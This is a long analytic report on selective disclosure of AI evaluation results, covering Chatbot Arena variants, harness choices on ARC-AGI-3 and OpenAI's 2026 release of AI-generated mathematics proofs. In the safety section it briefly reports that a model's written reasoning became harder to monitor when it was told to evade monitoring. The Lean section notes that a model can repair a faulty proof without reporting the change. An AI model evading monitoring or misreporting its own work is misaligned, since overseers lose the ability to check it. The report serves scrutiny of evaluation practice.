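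These changes deal with the noise and switched models, but the scores of discarded variants remain private. Arena's current rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still let a developer test several unreleased variants, receive the results privately and withdraw any of them. Only tests of publicly available models must run to the end and produce a published score. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. The rules set no fixed limit and don't require anyone to say how many variants were tested before the published one.

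### How accurate scores can make up a selective set

If developers often inflated individual scores, outsiders who repeated the tests should get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions and the second most popular benchmark in Baack and colleagues' ranking. It took the best model from each of eight developers for which it had its own results, and compared those results with the companies' reported scores. Mistral hadn't published a score, so Epoch used a third party's score that the company had endorsed.

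The last column below shows how large a gap would have had to be for Epoch's test to call it statistically significant.

| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Gap (points) | Gap needed for significance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
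| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

None of the gaps between the reported scores and Epoch's was significant. Six of the eight reported scores were higher, but that happens easily by chance, and the average gap was only 0.7 points. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

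This is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark. It can't rule out small ones, because the check would have missed anything under about 4 points, including the roughly 3 points that noise can add to a best-of-ten score. Epoch also checked only one benchmark and one model per developer, and a company might take more care with a benchmark that it knows outsiders will rerun.

A set of published scores can be selective even if every score is accurate. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 20 benchmarks, finds that it beats its main rival on ten, and publishes only those ten results. An outsider who repeats the ten tests will confirm every score, but readers of the announcement will get the impression that the new model always wins, when it wins half the time. Repeating the published tests can't reveal this, because nobody outside the company knows that it ran the other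 ten.

Someone who checked only Meta's GPQA score for Llama 4 Maverick would have found nothing wrong with the launch, because the score differed from Epoch's by no more than noise. But Meta had also been testing private variants on Chatbot Arena and had entered a customised version there.

### Choosing the test conditions

A developer can also run a single benchmark in several ways and choose among the results. The choice can matter a lot, as it did when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was tested on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions.

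Astra's score depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results for two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which treats all companies' models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. This harness keeps the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long conversations instead of losing them.

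ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before acting. Across six effort levels, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but never fell below 96.7% with OpenAI's features. The harness therefore made more difference than the effort setting. The run that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

OpenAI has a serious argument for its own harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July before Astra's release, explains that the standard software threw away the model's reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI's products do neither. When the company changed both settings for its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

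ARC Prize accepts that this is a fair question and now publishes both results. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. The other harness shows what a customer could get from Astra with the features OpenAI provides.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presented the results misleadingly. Its opening paragraphs gave Astra's score as 99.9% without mentioning a harness. A table further down put that score beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a footnote said that Astra had run with OpenAI's harness. Sol had run with the Standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage repeated the misleading comparison.

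The change of harness raised Astra's score by 37 points, far more than the 1.5 points that a different prompt added to GPT-4o's MMLU score.

OpenAI also states in its tables that each score is the highest at any effort level, a choice that can change the number readers see. According to The Next Web, the draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which is ARC Prize's figure for the maximum effort level. The 99.9% figure came from a lower effort level.

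Other numbers changed after publication. The Next Web reports that a Fortune journalist compared archived copies of the announcement and found five altered figures. Astra's rate of false statements on one test changed from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score OpenAI gave for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a mathematics benchmark fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the version, the harness and the run. That is true, but it also means a company often has several defensible numbers to choose from. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published score.

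OpenAI's announcement of Astra included some unfavourable results. Of the 40 rows in its tables, five show a Claude model ahead of Astra, including one on Humanity's Last Exam. But in another 13 rows, only OpenAI's models have scores, so readers can't tell how Astra compares with its rivals on those tests. OpenAI's footnotes explain some of these gaps.

### Safety results and system cards

None of the 231 benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' study tested for safety problems or bias. The researchers left out system cards, where companies usually put such results, so companies may still have run these tests. But people who read only the announcements in 2025 learned what the new models could do and almost nothing about how they might go wrong.

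Astra's announcement departed from that pattern. It included a table of six alignment results on whether the model stays within the limits people set for it. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all five rows where both had a score, but only one row included another company's models. OpenAI also reported in the text that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests with explicit instructions to evade monitoring, which was an unfavourable finding.

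A system card doesn't always supply the details that an announcement leaves out. The Next Web reports that two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked in Astra's system card for a description of the test of false statements and found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. Without that number, a reader can't judge whether a change from 4.2% to 2% is noise. On a test with 200 items, it would be a difference of about four answers.

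Developers of smaller open models can publish even less. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) tried to fill in a standard form from the published evaluation results of several models. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, they found 11 capability scores but no safety score or outside risk assessment. For OLMo-2, from the Allen Institute for AI, they found one safety score and no outside risk assessment. These examples can't show how common such gaps are, and Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model, which developers normally train further before putting it in a product.

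The broadest measure of company disclosure fell recently. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores major AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. The average can also change because the companies or the questions change, so the fall doesn't prove that each company became more secretive. AI21 Labs' score, for example, rose from 25 in 2023 to 66 in 2025.

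Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the index's 2025 ranking. The index's researchers think these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to aim for a high one. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked with the researchers to update them scored considerably higher. A high score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into disclosure, and it doesn't show that the evaluation results the company disclosed are typical of all the results it had.

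## What happened when OpenAI published selected mathematics results in 2026?

Outsiders can check a curated release unusually easily in mathematics, because anyone with the right training can test a published proof without access to the model. OpenAI made a series of mathematical claims between October 2025 and October 2026. Its largest release, on 6 October 2026, came with more detail than most of the others, but not enough to work out how often the model succeeds.

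### From the Erdős posts to the ten August proofs

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, claimed on X that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and partly solved 11 others. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a public website. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, Bloom called the claim "a dramatic misinterpretation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing research that he had missed. Weil deleted his post, and the researchers involved admitted the mistake.

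Finding those papers was useful. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, sees literature search as the most immediate use of AI in his field. But OpenAI's researchers had relied on a website's label to decide which problems were unsolved. Any company that publishes a list of "open problems solved" needs an expert in the field to confirm that each problem really was open.

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture by Erdős. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points on a flat surface can be exactly the same distance apart, and holds that this number grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) quotes Noga Alon of Princeton calling the result a "spectacular solution", and by August OpenAI could list five later papers that built on it. The main complaint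 was about credit. The mathematician Melanie Wood told Scientific American (*OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*) that the model hadn't cited very similar ideas in the literature.

OpenAI found the disproof while evaluating the model, so it presumably tried other problems too. Those attempts don't affect whether a single theorem is true, but they matter when a company offers a set of results as evidence of what its model can do.

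On 1 August, OpenAI published a selection of ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal version of Astra, its next major model, had found the arguments. People then used the same model to write them up, and the model translated each one into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Experts soon disputed the company's claim about how little progress others had made on the problems.

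OpenAI didn't say how many problems the model had tried, as Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out the same day. The company did say that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its GPT-5.6 Sol prices. This appears to be the total for all ten, or about $200 each, but Willison understood it as a limit of $2,000 for each problem.

The success rate is hard to estimate under either reading. With a budget of $1 million, OpenAI could have tried 5,000 problems at $200 each or 500 at $2,000 each, so ten successes would mean a success rate of at least 0.2% or 2%, respectively. That budget is realistic, since OpenAI later used millions of dollars' worth of computing power on a few famous problems. The cost per problem also covers only successful searches, and failed ones may have run longer.

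### Claims without details, and the mathematicians' response

On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents worked for about 88 hours to find the argument and another 17 to formalize and check it in Lean. The institute said the problem had "apparently" been solved and that the proof needed careful examination.

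Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports OpenAI's statement that it set its model to work on the Millennium problems only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one of them. Two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied.

Later in September OpenAI said that the model had "resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics". Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* adds that, according to the company, this had taken less than a month of training. OpenAI didn't name the problems or say when it would publish the proofs, so readers couldn't check the count. In August they could at least examine ten proofs, although they didn't know how many attempts lay behind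 them.

More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published an open letter, "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics", warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports a joint statement, with more than 8,000 signatures, that criticised OpenAI for announcing the Navier–Stokes result too quickly to write it up properly or cite earlier work.

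Under this pressure, OpenAI helped assemble the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), an independent panel of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group asked mathematicians how companies should release AI-generated results and received more than 600 replies. It published its recommendations on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's next release.

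### What OpenAI released on 6 October

OpenAI put the 722 manuscripts in a public GitHub repository, grouped into 372 families of related results, with an average of 1.9 manuscripts per family. A family can contain a main result, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

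The claimed results addressed some of the best-known questions in mathematics and computer science. One manuscript concerns the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium problem about where the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis implies that the function has no zeros at points whose real part is greater than 1/2. The manuscript claims to prove this for real parts greater than 7/8, which is weaker but still far beyond what mathematicians had known. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved the 7/8 result would get "an instant Fields Medal, no questions asked".

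The results came from an internal evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The company had expanded these evaluations because its models had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. It published the results that it judged significant enough, a criterion that outsiders can't check.

Most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included the zeta-function result and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. The average result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI told Scientific American nearly every paper came from a single prompt given to a single agent.

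Sources disagree about whether OpenAI published its prompts. Engadget and Scientific American say it didn't, but *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a line telling the model to resolve a problem and present a full solution even if the problem is "open". Perhaps OpenAI published a general template but not the prompt for each problem. The quoted instruction could encourage the model to persist, but also to present a faulty argument as finished.

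About 42% of the main results have a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. If each family has one main result, that is about 156 with a formal proof and 216 without. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that the company had published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may measure different things, since people can also check a proof without Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the results without formal proofs could have problems.

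### Why 4,000 problems don't give a success rate

Dividing the number of published results by the number of problems does not give the model's success rate. For the 4,000 problems, this calculation gives 18% if we count the 722 manuscripts and 9.3% if we count the 372 families.

Counting families is a better way to measure how many problems the model solved than counting manuscripts, because two proofs of the same theorem solve only one problem. But a family may answer several of the problems OpenAI posed, or make only partial progress on one. Some of the proofs may also be wrong, and the model may have solved problems that OpenAI considered too minor to publish.

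If each family answers exactly one of the 4,000 problems and every result with a Lean proof is correct, the success rate depends on how many of the other 216 results are correct and how many solved problems OpenAI left out.

| Assumption | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the results with Lean proofs are correct, and OpenAI left out no solved problems | 156 | 3.9% |
| Half of the other results are also correct | 264 | 6.6% |
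| All published results are correct | 372 | 9.3% |
| All are correct, and OpenAI left out 400 minor solved problems | 772 | 19.3% |
| All are correct, and the model failed on only 2,000 problems | 2,000 | 50% |

The last row gives an upper limit on the share of problems solved. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), OpenAI says its model left thousands of problems unsolved. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, the model solved no more than half. Errors in the published proofs could lower the rate from 9.3% to 3.9%, but solutions that OpenAI didn't publish could raise it to 50%. Checking every manuscript would therefore leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

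OpenAI could settle the question by publishing a table with one row for each problem it posed. Each row would show whether the model solved the problem, made partial progress, found an existing solution or failed, and whether OpenAI published the result. Rows for published results would also include the family. The table would be far shorter than the manuscripts, and readers wouldn't have to read any more proofs.

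The table should also give the number of attempts at each problem. "A single prompt given to a single agent" describes how a successful attempt worked, but not how many times OpenAI ran the same prompt.

The three-hour figure is incomplete for a similar reason, since it is an average over only the results, not all the problems posed. If the failed attempts also took three hours each, the whole evaluation used 12,000 hours, or about 32 hours for each published family. The higher figure is a better estimate for anyone planning to use the model on open problems, though it may still be too low, because an agent that doesn't find a proof may keep going until it reaches its limit.

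Even an exact success rate would depend on which problems OpenAI chose. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself, and OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model generated some of the 4,000 questions, and its success on those may be a poor guide to how it would do on questions that mathematicians bring to it.

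According to thezvi, the release covers 90 of the 500 most important open problems in Proof of Atlas, a ranking compiled outside OpenAI. If all 90 solutions are complete and correct, the model has solved at least 18% of that list, however many of the 500 OpenAI gave it. This percentage doesn't measure how often the model fails on problems it attempts, but OpenAI can't change it by leaving out failures.

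### Corrections and withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts on 7 October, a day after publishing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error, which invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 of the remaining 719 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions.

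Sources disagree about who found the problems. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit, while Infobae, citing Scientific American, says experts detected the error behind the withdrawals. If the internal audit found the error within a day, OpenAI could have caught it before publication by delaying the release by a day.

At the end of November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. It also cited an article in The Conversation reporting that some manuscripts had needed corrections because errors invalidated their conclusions. OpenAI records corrections as new versions and keeps the earlier ones public, so readers can see what changed.

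OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, in the first days after the release. That isn't an error rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many manuscripts the checkers had examined. If they had checked all 722, the figure would be reassuring, but if they had checked only 100, 17% of those would have needed changes and the other 622 would probably contain many more errors.

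Outside checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field, number theory. He told New Scientist that only seven seemed relevant to him and that only one had a formal proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. The absence of further withdrawals is therefore weak evidence that the remaining proofs are correct.

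Errors also affect more than one paper when manuscripts depend on each other. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he wasn't surprised an error had spread this way, and that OpenAI should have announced the results with Lean proofs first. That would have given the release a selection criterion outsiders could check, since a manuscript either has a Lean proof or doesn't. The three manuscripts OpenAI withdrew had no Lean proofs. However, requiring them could delay important results for a long time, because some areas of mathematics are much harder to formalize than others.

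### How far OpenAI followed the recommendations

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) distinguishes between papers that a mathematician understands and papers that nobody yet understands. For the first kind, it recommends that the mathematician responsible follow the usual academic route of posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. Most of the recommendations concern the second kind, which AI companies can now produce faster than anyone can read.

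The group wants companies to publish significant results as soon as possible and to pay for the work of understanding them, without directing that work. For each result, it asks for enough information to reconstruct how the model found it. When a company publishes many results at once, the group also asks for a document covering all of them that explains how the company chose the problems and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve, which would address the missing success rate.

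OpenAI said that it had "drawn on" the group's advice. The table compares the main requests with what it did.

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model's name | Called it an "internal frontier model" | Not met |
| The prompts for each result | Didn't publish them, according to press reports, though one line is public | Not met, or partly met at most |
| A summary of the model's reasoning for each result | Published 10 summaries for 372 families | Partly met |
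| The time and estimated cost for each result | Gave an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly met |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | Provided them for about 42% of main results and promised more | Partly met |
| A repository that no AI company controls | Used its own repository on GitHub | Not met |
| A record of later changes | Publishes new versions and keeps the old ones | Met |
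| The number of failed problems of comparable difficulty | Gave only the approximate total posed | Partly met |
| How it chose the problems | Said they came from an internal evaluation | Not met |
| Thorough citations and readable papers | Published papers of uneven quality and promised improvement | Partly met |
| Funding for people to understand the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes | Too early to judge |

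OpenAI had only a week between the recommendations and the release. That is a reasonable excuse for the missing formal proofs and perhaps for the choice of repository. The company says it is still looking at alternative repositories that the mathematical community would host. The short time doesn't explain why OpenAI left out information it must already have had, such as the model's name, the prompts and the list of problems. A company may have commercial reasons to keep a model's name or prompts private. It is harder to think of a commercial reason to withhold the list of failed problems, although rivals could use it to find the model's weaknesses.

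The request for failed problems of "comparable difficulty" has a weakness, because nobody knows exactly how hard an unsolved problem is. After the test, a company could decide that the problems its model failed were harder than those it solved and exclude them from the count. If mathematicians had the full list of problems tested, they could compare the difficulty themselves.

AGMAI began its recommendations by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that most scientists can't use, a practice it said it did not endorse. Its other recommendations are for companies that continue anyway. If companies stopped, mathematicians would run such tests themselves on models available to everyone, and could record failures as well as successes.

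OpenAI didn't agree to stop. In its October post, it said that continuing to evaluate its internal models on mathematics and other sciences was important for developing tools for those fields. A company also needs to know what a model can do before deciding whether to release it. OpenAI could test its models without announcing the results, but then valuable proofs might stay private for months, and AGMAI also wants companies to release significant results promptly.

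### Reasons for the release, and objections to it

OpenAI said it published the results to "push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics". It described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished academic papers. On this view, a flawed manuscript with a correct central idea is worth publishing now because mathematicians can repair it. OpenAI had been criticised in September for announcing more than 100 solutions without showing any. It published the proofs about three weeks later, which allowed its critics to check them.

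Some mathematicians welcomed the release. Michael Douglas of Harvard University said it began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result.

Others objected to the quality and quantity of the papers. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, found that the papers he looked at cited other mathematicians better than earlier ones had. The Association for Human Mathematics called the release a show of power rather than scholarship and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

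Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, though he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He argues that open science requires OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. This would add little to the reading burden that the other critics complain about, because even with a list of 4,000 problems, mathematicians would only need to look up the ones they know.

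He also objects to the claim that a single prompt was enough. He told Scientific American that until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate its results, people should "treat any claims about one-shotting problems with a single agent as unverified". "One-shotting" means solving a problem at the first attempt. Readers can check whether a proof is correct from its text, but even a perfect Lean proof doesn't show how many attempts the model made or whether a person gave it hints.

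Releasing the model would help others replicate the results, but replication will become harder with time. The proofs are now public, so a later version of the model may have been trained on them, and a model with web access could look them up. A fair test would require the version OpenAI evaluated, without internet access. Mathematicians could also give the released model new open problems and compare its success rate with any rate OpenAI publishes.

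### The withheld Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extended the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn an infinitely thin needle in every direction, to any number of dimensions. Another disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that OpenAI kept the 1,147-page third proof private.

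That proof concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. Solving the Millennium problem requires proving that the theory exists in a precise mathematical sense and has a property called a mass gap. OpenAI announced that its model had proved the existence part. The company gave the manuscript to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it.

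In November the committee released the Lean code with an assessment. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, then argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI's description had been extremely misleading. The official statement of the problem excludes weak existence, which means showing that some limiting theory exists without establishing the properties it should have. Woit says OpenAI's model produced this kind of proof. His tone is hostile, but he could make this specific argument only once he knew what the proof was meant to establish.

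The committee released the full manuscript later that month, after what it called "a good deal of controversy". It defended the delay by saying it had a responsibility to check an important claim before distributing it. But OpenAI had already publicised the claim, and as Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, nobody outside the committee could challenge it for about a month. The committee's defence would be a good reason for a journal to hold back a paper whose results nobody had announced.

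## What can stated selection criteria guarantee?

The committee that held back the Yang–Mills proof wanted to be convinced that it was correct. Developers also select results for being new, important, difficult or safe to publish. OpenAI claimed most of these qualities for its ten August results, saying, for instance, that the problems were of substantial interest to mathematicians. Outsiders can check some of these claims much more easily than others.

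### Correctness, and what a Lean check establishes

Correctness in mathematics is the easiest criterion to check, because a computer can do it if the proof is written in Lean. A small program called the kernel checks each step against the definitions and the axioms, the statements the proof assumes. The kernel either accepts or rejects the proof, so the person applying the criterion has no discretion.

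Lean's check is only as good as the proof's assumptions. Lean lets an author write "sorry" in place of a missing step. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that the editor still shows check marks for a theorem when the gap is in an earlier result it relies on. An author can also add axioms. Lean's documentation gives the example of an axiom that false is true, which can be used to prove in one line that 2 equals 5. One command lists every axiom behind a theorem and exposes any gaps. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any other needs an explanation. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a blog post by the company noze, OpenAI's August proofs use only those three.

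Lean's documentation groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with deliberate attempts to mislead, because an AI's code might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool called comparator, which rebuilds the proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly the statement a trusted person wrote. The remaining danger is that this person wrote the wrong statement.

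*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that a team translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. The team then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes. The models found errors in 11 of the 50 translations that the human review had missed. In seven other cases, the published theorem itself was false as written because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one.

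A slip in a definition can also make a theorem empty. If the theorem covers every object with certain properties, but the slip means that no such object exists, the theorem is trivially true and Lean accepts it. *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) reports a search for such slips, in which a GPT-6 Astra agent attacked the team's code for several hours by trying to prove a result that the team believed was out of reach. The audit found one mismatch with a published source and one published statement that was itself wrong.

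AI review can miss errors too. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project that formalized part of the theory of machine learning, reports three wrong statements that a model missed in several rounds of judging its own work. A person found them by constructing counterexamples. In the Annals project, by contrast, the models checked what people had written. A developer would therefore be unwise to let the model that wrote a proof approve its statement. OpenAI's repository labelled the August proofs "agent-reviewed", according to noze, but it also listed the 12 formal statements that a person would need to read. Reading those is far less work than reading the 249-page manuscript.

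*EconCSLib* (2026), a Lean project for research in economics and computation, has a more systematic remedy. It displays each paper's statement next to the Lean version, and a reviewer records whether they match. The project keeps the reviewer's name and the date, so later readers can see who approved the translation.

Even when the formal statement is right, a Lean check establishes that the theorem is true, not that the accompanying paper proves it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked for a Lean version of this argument, and ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The kernel accepted it because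 it checks only the Lean proof, not the original argument. A model that keeps revising its code until the kernel accepts it may therefore repair a faulty proof without reporting the change.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. One step in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to a given order by using another function's derivatives up to four orders higher. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to five orders higher, so it verifies a weaker claim than the paper makes. In another step, the Lean proof reaches a different bound from the paper's by a different method. OpenAI's own model Astra identified each mismatch in about three minutes once the researchers pointed it to the right passage, so OpenAI could have made such checks with little effort before publishing.

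The mismatches don't show that the paper is wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that it is. Hindustan Times reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only needs the theorem can rely on the Lean code if it states the theorem correctly, but one who wants to reuse a step from the paper has to check that step.

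Human reviewers have more discretion than the Lean kernel. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined 18 assessments of the August results, written for their own review project. They found no confirmed error in a main result. But two reviewers of the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture disagreed about whether it needed minor or major revision. One considered parts too compressed to verify, although OpenAI had supplied a Lean proof. In another chapter, an early audit reported an error that didn't exist. Software had dropped a bar over a symbol while extracting text from the PDF, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

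### Novelty and the dispute over the August results

Specialists check whether a result is new by searching the literature, and at most they can report that they found no earlier version of it. Reference works are a poor substitute for this search because they can be out of date. Sienicki and Sienicki found that Wolfram MathWorld still listed a question related to Ehrhart's conjecture as open after a preprint had claimed to settle it. The person applying a selection criterion also decides what counts as the same problem and what counts as progress.

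In its August release, OpenAI originally wrote that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems* repeated the claim that each problem had been open that long. Within days, specialists objected to how OpenAI had presented two of the results.

One result concerns groups, which are sets of objects with a rule for combining them. A group is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it, and mathematicians had wondered for more than 25 years whether every group is sofic. Astra found a group that is not. Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that the key step in this result combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Francesco Fournier-Facio of the University of Cambridge argued that these papers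 showed people had not been stuck on the problem.

The Rényi Institute (2026) in Hungary, where Gábor Kun works, explains the connection. Kun had proved that the finite networks approximating certain groups split into well-connected pieces. He and Andreas Thom had worked out what follows when a good approximation consists of a single piece. Astra found a way to extract one suitable piece, so Kun and Thom's theorem applied. The institute has an interest in crediting its own researcher, but it also notes that OpenAI's manuscript lists both theorems as principal inputs.

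The other disputed result improves the limit on how densely balls can fill a space of many dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator had published in 2016, which OpenAI presented as its own in its paper. He said this pointed to research misconduct. His accusation is more serious than Fournier-Facio's, but it concerns credit and doesn't by itself show that anyone had improved the limit during the decade. A paper from early 2016 would also fall just outside that period.

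OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It planned small updates to the paper. This didn't answer the complaint about progress, but OpenAI did change the announcement to say that each result solves a long-standing open problem or makes substantial progress on one. Scientific American considers the new wording more accurate. It is also harder to refute, because it no longer denies that other people had made progress.

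On a broad reading of "main result", Kun and Thom's theorem was clearly progress. OpenAI could have defended its first wording by taking the phrase to mean only the existence of a non-sofic group, which nobody had proved before. But by that standard, no yes-or-no question sees progress until someone answers it, however close researchers have come. Fournier-Facio thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit earlier work in the paper and blamed the company's publicity for the exaggeration.

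### Importance, difficulty and safety to publish

Specialists have to judge how important a result is, and the best evidence comes after publication. Fournier-Facio has since used OpenAI's approach to construct further non-sofic groups, and so have Kun and Thom, according to Sienicki and Sienicki. The result was evidently important, even though OpenAI had understated earlier progress. But a developer has to predict such uses when choosing what to publish, and a criterion like "significant enough" lets the developer include or exclude almost any result.

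A problem can stay open because few people have tried it, so the number of years it has been open is easy to count but may not show how difficult it is. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a mathematician's joke that only one person, "dan", had seriously tried the problem in his own field in the past decade.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the ten August problems to Anthropic's Claude Fable, with a generic prompt and no internet access, and reported that it solved five within a day. But he already knew that a model could solve the problems, so his test can't show how Fable would compare with Astra on OpenAI's original list, which included problems Astra failed to solve.

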